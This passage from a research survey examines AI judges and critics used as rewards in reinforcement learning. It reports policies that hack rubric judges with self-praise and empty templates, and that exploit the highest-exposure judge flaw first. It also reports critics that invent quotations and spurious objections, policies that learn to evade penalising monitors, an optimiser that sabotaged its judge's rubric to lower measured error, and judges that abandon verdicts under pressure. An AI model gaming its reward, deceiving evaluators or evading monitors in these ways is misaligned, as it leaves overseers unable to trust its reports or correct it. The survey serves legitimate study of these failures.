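| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Known capitals Llama then refused | Known capitals Qwen then refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
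| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Four bad labels among 750 training questions made Llama refuse most of the questions in a category. But some of the damage came from strictness alone, as the first row shows. When the researchers used random rejections to make Llama equally cautious overall, it refused about half of the questions about former-state capitals, presumably because it was already less sure of them.

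The evidence is clearer at a more lenient setting, where a judge accepts as many answers as the answer key does. With random rejections at that rate, Llama lost only 4–5% of the capitals. In a copy of the Qwen judge's rejections at this setting, accepting all 12 answers led Llama to refuse 5% of the capitals, while rejecting all 12 led it to refuse 90%. There were only three runs of each version, but Llama lost far more capitals in every run with the 12 answers rejected than in any run with them accepted.

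At this setting, the loss varied widely between real judges. Llama refused 42% of the capitals on average after training with the Qwen judge and 38% with the Mistral judge, but 3% and 7% with the other two. Single runs with the Qwen judge ranged from 10% to 68%. A developer could therefore train a policy several times without seeing the problem, then get a bad run.

The usual measurements would not reveal this loss. In the runs where the researchers set the 12 verdicts by hand at the lenient setting, policies that had lost the capitals and policies that had kept them both said "I don't know" to only 6–8% of the ordinary test questions. Losing the category lowered their reward by less than three points on a 100-point scale, which a developer would be unlikely to notice without a comparison. Strict judges shifted their policies' refusals of known answers to particular kinds of question, but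 caused no more of these refusals overall than equally strict random rejections did.

Capitals of former states could have been an exception, especially since the researchers built this test after noticing the rejections in their training data. They therefore used the training verdicts to choose another kind of question, "In what country is X?", and tested the policies on 2,569 new questions of that kind. Policies trained by strict judges refused 83% of the country questions that the untrained Llama had answered correctly and with near-complete consistency. Policies trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

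### Graders that did less damage

AI labels are not always harmful. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge, neither policy learned to refuse any capital it had known, even though the judge did not see the correct answers. The Qwen judge also did no damage when it was shown the correct answer and left at its normal setting. With the answer key, Llama lost 2% of the capitals and Qwen lost none. Better judges may solve much of the problem on questions they can answer reliably, but they don't help with work that no available judge can assess.

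False rejections from an answer key can also spread. On another question set, NQ-open, the key accepted only a few phrasings and rejected 37–39% of correct answers. These rejections occurred across all kinds of question, and the policies became less likely to answer at all. Llama said "I don't know" to 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs gave that reply to every question.

These scattered errors didn't cancel because "I don't know" earned a fixed reward of 0.5. If a policy is right with probability q and the grader rejects 38% of right answers, answering earns 0.62q on average, which beats 0.5 only if q is above about 0.81. With a perfect grader, q would only need to be above 0.5. If the grader rejects right answers at the same rate for two competing answers, false rejections shrink the gap between their average rewards but don't reverse it. The same errors favour declining over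 answering because they lower only the reward for answering.

Yue and Vance also tried a grader with no knowledge of its own. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, the grader used that answer as the key. Otherwise, it rewarded only "I don't know". Across six combinations of policy and question set, the resulting policies earned on average 0.2 points less than those trained with the real answer key. They refused 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the capitals of former states that they had known, compared with 82% and 98% for policies trained with the strictest Qwen judge.

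This method did as well as the answer key because the judges' knowledge had added so little. But it needs a policy whose confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. On one question set, Qwen often gave the same wrong answer repeatedly. Answers it gave 20 to 25 times were correct only 47% of the time, and the method did 3.4 points worse than the key. A developer needs some labelled questions to check for this problem.

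The study's evidence is narrow because the policies were small, their answers were a few words long, and the judges wrote no critiques. A penalty also kept the policies close to their untrained versions. Without it, 22% to 94% of their answers to new questions changed, so mistakes about single answers might spread further when training is less constrained. The researchers also looked for the effect in open-ended requests, both harmful and harmless, but couldn't test it because the judges' mistaken rejections didn't cluster by category. The study shows that a few mistaken labels that follow a pattern can make a policy fail on a whole category of questions, but not how often this happens in ordinary training, which depends on how often judges' errors form patterns.

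### Do juries of judges help?

If different judges made unrelated errors, a majority vote could remove most of those errors. Yue and Vance tried this with their five judges. The jury was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, but at the same strictness it rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 former-state answers. Llama then refused 95% of the capitals, and Qwen refused 85%.

The judges wrongly rejected too many of the same answers. On PopQA, when one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also did 76–88% of the time. A looser jury might still have helped. When the researchers relaxed the jury until it rewarded as many wrong answers as single judges did at the 50% setting, it rejected two of the 12 answers for one policy and four for the other, while single judges rejected four to eight. The researchers didn't train a policy with that jury.

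Statisticians describe this loss of independence by converting a panel into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the truth, and people often disagree on such items, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings.

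Stronger judges don't seem to be more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had also found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. Some overlap is expected, since the questions that strong models still get wrong are likely to be hard or misleading. But when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by weaker models, the correlation between the leading models barely changed.

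The weaker models made different mistakes from the leading ones. Errors by a leading model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07, and a mixed panel of 11 judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes. On one dataset, the mixed panel's majority verdicts were the most accurate of any combination. On the other, the three leading models did better by themselves (93.3% against 91.5%), since independence helps little when the judges are often wrong.

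Other results are also divided. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which covers labels for products in online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth only 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still beat each of its members. A developer who doesn't know which judge is best may reasonably prefer a jury. But unanimous agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if the judges' errors were independent, and a jury helps least against a doubt that most of its members share.

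Judges can make the same mistakes on individual questions without sharing a doubt about a whole topic. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest effect was a preference for certain answer letters, due mostly to one small model, and only a marginal excess remained without it. This is some evidence against the critics, since it suggests that errors don't usually fall into clear groups. However, Ali studied models' own answers to multiple-choice questions, and a judge's verdicts could have patterns that its answers lack, especially when a high threshold turns slight doubts into rejections.

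### Training on a model's own labels again and again

Patterned errors would be more serious if each round of training strengthened them. The closest evidence in the survey by Gupta and Joshi comes from policies that label their own answers during training, usually by treating the most common answer to each question as correct.

Rewarding answers that match the majority can work surprisingly well at first. In one case, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. Wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so most of them didn't match the wrong majority answer and correctly received no reward. On a small set of competition problems, this training raised a model's score from 12.9% to 40.2%.

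A study compared several such rewards in longer training on larger collections, and every one eventually led to collapse, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the policy's reward kept rising. As the policy becomes more certain, it begins to repeat the same wrong answers, so agreement no longer indicates that an answer is correct. Yue and Vance took their majority answers from the untrained policy and kept them fixed, which may be why none of their 18 main runs with that grader collapsed.

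Average scores can hide this damage too. Across three models, training on their own labels kept first-attempt accuracy flat or raised it, but the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%. In one experiment, outside checking that supplied correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

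These experiments follow one policy through one run, so they don't show what happens when a developer trains a model on AI labels, uses it to judge the next model, and repeats the process. Errors could plausibly grow over generations, because the Llama policies went further than their judges. But those policies still retained knowledge of the capitals they refused to name, so they might have judged another model's answers about them correctly.

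### Would written reasons have exposed the pattern?

The strict Qwen judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being correct as the capital of the Roman Republic, but rejected it because the threshold was 98%. If the judge had written an honest critique, it would have called the answer almost certainly right, and a person who read that next to the rejection would have quickly overturned it.

That is a good argument for advisory critiques. If a person had reversed nine in ten of the 11 false rejections, about one would have remained. In the experiments, a policy never lost more than 12% of the capitals when the judge rejected at most two of the 12 answers. The drawback is the amount of reading, because a judge that accepts 35% of 750 answers rejects about 490.

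Someone who read only a sample would probably have missed the pattern. A random 50 of the 750 critiques would contain two or more of the 11 false rejections only about one time in six, and even a reader who saw two mistakes about vanished countries might not recognize a pattern. Reasoning before the verdict doesn't seem to make judges' errors much more independent, since Kohli found that the shortage of independent votes persisted when the models reasoned step by step.

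Yue and Vance instead recommend counting rejections before training. A developer can collect the answers that the untrained policy gives consistently, have the judge score them, and see for which kinds of question it rejects most answers. This needs no answer key. The strict judges rejected 75% of the consistent answers about former states, compared with 46% and 39% of all consistent answers from the two policies. But the developer has to choose the right categories. Capital questions as a whole had the lowest rejection rate of the ten kinds that the researchers counted for Llama, at 18%, because most of them were about familiar countries. A developer who hadn't counted former states separately would have found that rate reassuring. If several written critiques had included the same doubt, such as whether a country that no longer exists can have a capital, the developer might have thought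 to separate them.

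## Does training teach a model to exploit its judge?

The strict judges in the trivia experiments by Yue and Vance did most of their harm by rejecting right answers. A judge that accepts wrong answers can lead to reward hacking instead. Those answers may be easier to learn than right ones, and if the policy learns to write them, its reward rises but its work gets no better.

### Quality, bias and noise

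Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, divide a judge's score into three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise.

Noise here means the random errors described in the previous section. Bias means the patterned ones, which give extra credit for features that don't improve an answer, such as length or flattery. Reward hacking happens when training raises the average bias while true quality stays flat or falls.

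Suppose a policy writes eight equally good answers to a question, and the judge gives seven of them 0.4 and the eighth, which praises itself, 0.9. The training algorithm then pushes the eighth answer up by about 2.6 units and each of the others down by about 0.4. If the high score came from noise, a different kind of answer would probably benefit next time and the effects would largely cancel, but self-praise earns its bonus every time. Because the algorithm divides by the spread of the scores, a bonus of only 0.05 would produce the same pushes. Real answers also differ in quality, though, and those differences would often hide such a small bonus.

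In ordinary training, nobody can observe the three parts separately. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore built CHERRL, an environment where they know the bias because they added it. They trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of tasks, one about following instructions and one about health. One AI judge scored each answer against a rubric. A second checked only whether the answer had a chosen feature, and added 0.5 to the score if it did. The researchers tried four features on each set: certain words, a certain layout, phrases of blessing, and self-praise.

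In six of the eight combinations, the policy learned to exploit the bonus. Its total score kept rising while the first judge's score levelled off or fell. In the other two, the policy may have produced the feature too rarely to learn that it was rewarded. Exploiting the bonus could also leave a policy worse than before training. On the health benchmark, the untrained model scored 42.8, a policy trained without the added bias scored 47.4, and one that had learned to praise itself scored 36.1.

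Hacking began between steps 68 and 478, depending on the run. To explain the difference, the researchers compared how often each feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. Self-praise was much less common in good answers than in poor ones, and the policies took more than 450 steps to exploit it. The chosen words and the blessings were about equally common in both, and in those runs hacking began between steps 68 and 116. Training strengthens good answers first, so a feature that often accompanies them probably spreads with them. This kind of bias would be hard to notice early because the answers are improving while it spreads.

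Wang and colleagues also tested whether an observer without the separate scores could tell when hacking began. They gave an AI agent the training logs, which contained the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores but nothing about the added bias. The agent compared early answers with late ones, guessed the shortcut, and measured how common it was at different steps to find when it spread. Over the six runs with hacking, the best version of the agent gave estimates that were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the hacking in three of the six runs. A single answer that praises itself looks harmless, and the problem becomes clear only when self-praise has spread across the policy's answers.

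All six runs contained a single, clearly defined kind of hacking, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm or how it would handle several biases at once.

### Rubric rewards and a second judge

Real judges have biases that nobody added, so a developer needs another way to detect them. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a second judge that was stronger than the training judge and came from a different company. The researchers, mainly at Scale AI, a training-data supplier, trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini scoring the answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers to questions from other benchmarks. Sonnet's grades never affected the reward. It cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini, so it was too expensive to score every training answer.

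On medical questions, both judges at first gave the 8-billion-parameter model rising scores. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600. Late in training, the model's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late answer to a science question reached the length limit.

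If Sonnet were only a consistently stricter judge, its whole curve would be lower, but it wouldn't fall while the other rises. Yang and colleagues can't rule out that Sonnet's errors changed as the answers changed, though the empty templates suggest that quality did decline.

The rubric can also be at fault. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two problems. A weak judge may decide that an answer meets rubric items when stronger judges decide it doesn't. A rubric may also lead even strong judges to favour answers that judges without the rubric rate as worse overall. Yang and colleagues gave the same rubric to a stronger judge, which exposes only the weak judge's mistakes.

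Their remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's items at each training step and scores all the answers to a prompt on the items that remain. A template that satisfies a generic item, such as one asking for good organisation, then earns credit only some of the time.

To see why this might help, suppose one answer leads its group by four points on a single item, while another leads by one point on each of four items. If each item has an even chance of being dropped, both leads average two points. But the first lead is always either four or zero, while the second is between one and three about seven times in eight. Training therefore favours the first answer less consistently, so the model may be slower to learn tricks that satisfy only one item. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

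| Sonnet's score for the 8-billion-parameter model | Peak | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical, about half the items dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half the items dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Most of the benefit came from items that ask for substance. On science questions, when the program dropped half the items, Sonnet considered 55.9% of the items asking for a comparison to be met, up from 41.9%. Some rubrics contain near-duplicate items, so one copy can still reward a trick after the program drops the other. Dropping similar items together improved the results further.

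Scale Labs (2026) calls rubric dropout a one-line fix with virtually no overhead. The overhead is low, but calling it a fix is generous. With half the items dropped, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points under the full rubric. Dropping 60% of the items gave slightly worse medical results than dropping none. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

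The table suggests another remedy, which is to use Sonnet's grades to decide when to stop training. The policy trained on the full rubric would then have kept its peak score, which was higher than the later average with dropout. The peaks are slightly inflated because each is the highest of about 30 measurements, but on science questions the difference is ten points. This remedy works only as long as the second judge's grades remain reliable.

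### Would a better judge be enough?

Wang's study of judge hacking, mentioned in the first section, measured how much the choice of judge matters. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics and tested 12 pairings of policy and judge. The judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, stayed unchanged during training, and never saw the correct answers. The table shows the smaller policy's results with four judges, on new problems, before training and after 150 steps.

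| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

No pairing raised average accuracy by more than four percentage points at any stage. To check whether the policies could learn more in so few steps, Wang repeated the training with an answer key as the reward. The larger policy then gained 5.4 points, which suggests that the judges had limited its improvement. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which was within the margin of error, so its failure to improve may have had nothing to do with the judges. However, the weaker judges did contribute to its decline when it was trained with them.

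The accepted wrong answers were mostly fluent solutions with a mistake. For example, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution in which the policy correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Policies fooled the better judges less deeply. Wang's measure of depth is

depth = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

where A₀ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted at the start and A is the share it accepts later. A depth of 1 means that the judge accepts every wrong answer. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge went from accepting 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers to accepting 47%, a depth of about 0.37. The depth was 0.82 for the 3-billion-parameter version and 0.98 for the smallest. A larger judge from the same family was always harder to fool, but size was a poor guide across families. Judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters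 from three families ended at depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

A rival view is that the gap between judge and policy matters most. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) argue that hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy. Developers will face this situation if they use each generation of models to judge the next.

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. When the judge's verdict was the only reward, the reward kept rising, but the model's accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting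 its replies to fewer than 50 words, and the model began exploiting it sooner.

That experiment fits both views, because weakening the judge also widens the gap. To separate them, researchers need policy-judge pairings with similar gaps but different judges. Wang reports some evidence of this kind. The 3-billion-parameter judge had a bigger advantage over the small policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one, so on the gap view it should have resisted exploitation at least as long. Instead, it reached a depth of 0.3 about 2.6 times sooner.

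This counts against the gap view, but not decisively. Wang acknowledges that 12 pairings are too few to separate the explanations statistically. Only one pairing had a judge smaller than its policy, and that judge solved the problems about as well as the policy did. Kenton and colleagues are concerned with judges that the policy has outgrown, which Wang's experiments hardly cover. The judges also answered only yes or no, without reasoning first. (Claude Opus 5.5 ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, and Wang checked the figures.)

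Kenton and colleagues also found that a policy trained with an answer key got much more reward on training problems than on new ones, but the gap was far smaller when a judge provided the reward. Learning to convince a judge seems to carry over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics, which helps explain why judges are so vulnerable. A trick that convinces the judge on one problem may work on all of them, while a mathematical method is useful only for some. Yue and Vance similarly found that patterned judgments spread to new questions and isolated mistakes mostly don't.

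### Which flaw does a policy find first?

A judge may have many flaws that a particular policy never finds. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first. They studied mathematics judges that see the correct answer and are usually reliable, but that sometimes accept replies containing no mathematics at all. Their prediction uses a quantity called exposure:

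exposure = N × p × a,

where N is the number of answers in each training step, p is the share of answers that follow a given pattern, and a is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. In their experiments, N was 256. Suppose a policy produces one pattern in 4% of answers and the judge accepts it 30% of the time. Its exposure is about 3.1 rewarded answers per step. A second pattern that fools the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.5% of answers has an exposure of about 1.2. The policy should exploit the first pattern sooner, although the judge is much more easily fooled by the second.

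To test this, Lyu and colleagues put 14 known patterns into a small model's fine-tuning data in different amounts, then trained the model with seven different judges. The model exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs, and the one the model produced most often in only two.

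In six more runs, the researchers inserted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure predicted one as the first flaw and either acceptance or frequency alone predicted the other. Exposure predicted correctly in all six runs. It predicts only the first flaw, though, and in some runs that flaw was later replaced by a pattern that the judge accepted more often.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted only about a fifth of the answers to these problems, so an accepted trick was unusual in its group and training reinforced it by 1.7 to 2.0 units. On easy problems, the judges accepted more than 60% of answers, and training reinforced the same trick by only 0.7 to 0.8 units. If this holds more widely, AI judges are most vulnerable to exploitation on the difficult tasks where developers most want to use them.

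The study also complicates Wang's finding about better judges, because it suggests that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers isn't a reliable guide to how it will respond to strange ones. Two of the seven judges were versions of the same model, one of which had further training in checking answers. That judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but on hard problems policies exploited it in all three runs and the original in only one.

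Without the deliberate fine-tuning, these flaws would probably have stayed hidden. Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers followed any of the 14 patterns, and three runs without the added patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The experiments show which flaw a policy exploits first when it already produces several of the patterns, but they don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary training. Newer judges may also be harder to fool this way. One with 27 billion parameters accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems.

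Fluent mistakes don't require such help. Wang's smaller policy got most of its sampled answers wrong before training, and the 3-billion-parameter judge accepted about a quarter of the wrong ones, so about a fifth of all the policy's answers were both wrong and rewarded from the start. Plausible errors have very high exposure, in Lyu and colleagues' terms, which may be why Wang's policies learned to exploit them within a few dozen steps.

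### When the judge also reads a critique

Advisory critiques don't remove this pressure. If the judge's approval is the reward, training favours answers that the judge approves after reading the critique, so the policy learns to get past the judge and the critic together.

In the best-known early evidence, 2024 experiments by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, RLHF raised human evaluators' approval but barely changed correctness, so it had mainly increased the bias in their judgments. Similar results with AI judges followed. Wang describes a 2026 experiment by Zhou in which a judge passed a growing share of a policy's answers while accuracy stayed flat. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues found that judges that reason before deciding are harder to exploit, but that policies trained with them did well with a stronger judge partly by writing adversarial answers.

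The human evaluators in the 2024 experiments had no critic. Kenton and colleagues tested whether one would have helped, though with an AI judge instead of people. The same model acted as the policy, which wrote a solution, and as the critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. The judge read both and voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solution, the policy received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

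With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with peaks of 72.6% with the judge alone and 77.3% with an answer key. With the judge alone, the policy learned to include passages that looked like the judge's own assessment, and nearly every solution contained them by 60% of the way through training. By then, the judge's replies had shrunk from about 3,000 words to 500 and become more superficial. The policy didn't learn to include such passages when it was trained with the critic.

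This is the strongest support so far for using critiques as advice during training. The two-point gain is modest, but the stability is useful because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked. With the weakened judge, letting the policy reply to the critique made the verdicts even more reliable.

However, training also taught the critic to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, the critiques kept growing until the critic won almost every case, because the judge was biased towards long critiques. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think this kind of training teaches models to exploit the judge by default, unless developers restrict them.

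Even with a word limit, the critic became less honest. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded anything and had begun to quibble about the wording of the problems. With a weaker judge, the critic made up quotations and falsely accused the policy of misreading the question. Kenton and colleagues note a similar result in Wells and colleagues (2026), where the policy's accuracy rose while the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

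A critic can therefore improve a policy without writing trustworthy critiques. In one test with the weakened judge, the researchers told the policy to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead. Training overrode the policy's instructions, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as it did without them. The critic kept inventing errors, and the judge's verdicts were worse. A developer who only wants a better policy might accept this, but the critiques would mislead anyone who later relied on them.

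Leaving the critic untrained is an obvious response, but in preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues it worked no better than using the judge alone. They also trained a critic, using an answer key to reward it when the judge reached the right verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model quickly learned to classify solutions correctly when it didn't have to convince anyone. The model could evidently recognise many of the errors, but the judge was either hard to persuade or too inconsistent to learn from.

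### Keeping some critics out of the reward

Training on a critic's findings can also make those findings less informative. In the first section's example of 100 answers, 30 were flawed. The critic passed 62 answers, six of them flawed, so the chance of a flaw was about 10% among the answers it passed, compared with 30% among all answers. Suppose the developer rewards a policy for answers that the critic passes, and the policy learns to write answers that the critic almost never flags, but 30 in every 100 are still flawed. An answer that the critic passes then has about a 30% chance of being flawed, so the developer learns almost nothing from the critic's approval, even though the critic hasn't changed. Wang's OLMo judge came close to this extreme when it accepted every final answer from a policy that was right 2% of the time.

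Training might instead have removed the flaws, in which case the critic would pass nearly everything because nearly everything was sound. The critic's record would look the same in both cases. The developer needs evidence from a source that hasn't shaped the reward to tell them apart. Yang and colleagues used Sonnet's grades for this purpose. If they had used those grades as the reward, a rise in them would have been as ambiguous as the rise in GPT-4o mini's.

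Monitors that look for cheating have the same problem. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that policies penalised by a monitor during training can learn to evade it, even when the monitor is highly accurate beforehand. They also built artificial monitors whose errors were random. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate, because random errors left the policy no pattern to exploit. With the 90% version, cheating on a programming task earned an average reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. Because a real monitor's errors follow patterns, its accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work as a penalty.

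Using monitors in training can reduce hacking. Wong and colleagues designed better penalties for two other tasks, medical conversations and short biographies, and some of these penalties brought hacking down to its level before training. A developer who keeps every monitor out of the reward gives up that benefit. It seems sensible to train with some critics and monitors and reserve others for checking the result.

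When a reserved critic finds a problem, the developer can repair the task, the rubric or the judge, and then train again. The critic therefore still has some influence on training. If the developer repeats the process until the critic finds nothing, the final policy may have passed partly because the critic misses its flaws. But a few rounds of repair put far less pressure on the critic than thousands of rewards would.

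The reserved critic should also differ from those used in training. Wang took wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges and gave them to a Llama judge. Those that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled Llama, while those that had fooled the two larger ones fooled it to a depth of 0.07 to 0.36. A critic from another model family could therefore catch many of the answers that get past the training judge. It would catch fewer if both were leading models, because Hossain and colleagues found that such models share many errors.

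Some checks can be done without a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems in which one AI model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions to improve a measured score. In one early version, the model being improved was a judge that rated program code from 1 to 5. The optimiser replaced the judge's scoring rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped giving ratings. The surrounding program recorded each missing rating as a 3. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's real ratings, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the ruined instructions.

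Wahi concludes that an AI judge should act as an adviser, and that fixed mechanical checks should be able to overrule its approval. The paper also recommends planting test cases that no honest system could pass, so that a perfect score is evidence of cheating. The paper is one engineer's account of ten mostly small test suites, and the optimiser changed instructions instead of training a model. Still, a check for missing ratings would have stopped the failure at once, however persuasive the writing. Mechanical checks can catch a broken format or a stolen answer key, but they can't establish whether a well-written legal opinion is right.

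## Do critics side with the answer they review?

Developers need critics where mechanical checks fall short, but critics can be too lenient. A critic may approve an answer because the user likes it, because it resembles what the critic would have written, or because it comes with persuasive reasoning. These tendencies have different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix another.

### When the user has an opinion

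In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues asked AI assistants for feedback on maths solutions, arguments and poems. They repeated the requests with an added sentence, such as "I really like the poem" or "I did not write the argument". The assistants gave the same text more positive feedback when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and more negative feedback when the user claimed to dislike it.

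*Jagged Judges* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that models give way because human preference data rewards them for it. A model trained on such data presumably stays agreeable when a developer uses it as a critic.

Such a critic can look reliable on average and still train a policy to flatter users. Suppose a critic accepts 10% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones, but both rates rise to 60% when the user has stated a mistaken view. On those prompts, J, the gap between the average rewards of right and wrong answers, is 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the labels reward agreeing with the user's mistake. If one prompt in ten includes a mistaken view, J over all prompts is still 0.7.

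A second AI judge may miss the problem if it has the same preferences as the first. In one CHERRL experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a policy on instruction-following tasks with a bonus for self-praise. Its score on a strict instruction-following test fell from 31.7 to 23.7. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares pairs of answers, it scored 10.5, against 10.3 before training and 8.5 after training without the bonus. They suspect the Arena-Hard judge favored the style the policy had learned.

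### Critics that back down

A critic may also raise a correct objection and withdraw it when someone disagrees. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then challenged each answer with a different one from another model. About half of the original answers were right. The models abandoned 45.2% of their correct answers when the challenge included the other model's full reasoning, and 75.7% when it was a bare assertion such as "The answer should be C". They also abandoned 92.9% of their wrong answers after the bare assertion, so they may have taken it as an instruction.

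*Jagged Judges*, a paper from Meta, tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as judges of questions such as whether a text is toxic. Challenges that added no information, such as repeating the question, changed 2–9% of verdicts, depending on the model. A single false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed with the verdict changed about 27%. When another model wrote each challenge to suit the conversation so far, about 20% of verdicts had changed after one challenge and about half after ten.

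The researchers had deliberately chosen borderline items. On one unfiltered sample, scripted challenges changed verdicts 5 to 13 percentage points less often than on those items, but adaptive challenges changed them about as often.

Where the researchers could compare verdicts with a correct one, 56–63% of the changes under scripted pressure were for the worse, as were 70% under adaptive pressure. They conclude that sycophancy overpowers accurate reassessment. But a judge that is right on 70% of yes-or-no items, and changes its verdict equally often whether it is right or wrong, would also make 70% of its changes for the worse. The figures show that indiscriminate pressure lowers accuracy, but not that judges abandon correct verdicts more readily than wrong ones. In Kim and Khashabi's experiments, every model abandoned wrong verdicts more readily than correct ones.

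Pressure could add objections as well as remove them. With yes-or-no verdicts, more of the changes went towards "unsafe" or "toxic" than away from it, while on a five-point scale more went the other way. These judges were defending a verdict, whereas a critic that had described a specific flaw might hold out better because it could point to the flaw again.

When a developer uses verdicts as labels, usually nobody argues with the judge. A policy can still include an argument in its answer. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, solutions came to include passages that looked like the judge's own assessment. With advisory critiques, the risk that an argument sways the judge is greater if the user or the policy can reply before the judge decides.

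### Do models prefer their own answers?

Early studies reported that AI judges favour their own answers. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) recounts two explanations. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) linked the preference to models' ability to recognise their own writing. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) attributed it to familiarity, because judges give higher scores to wording to which they assign a higher probability, and a model assigns the highest probability to wording like its own.

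A model that writes better answers than its rivals should prefer its own. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts an independent estimate of an answer's quality from the score the model gives its own answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a model and outside judges rank the same medical answer. If the model ranks its own answer first and the outside judges rank it 2.5 on average, the bias is 1.5 places.

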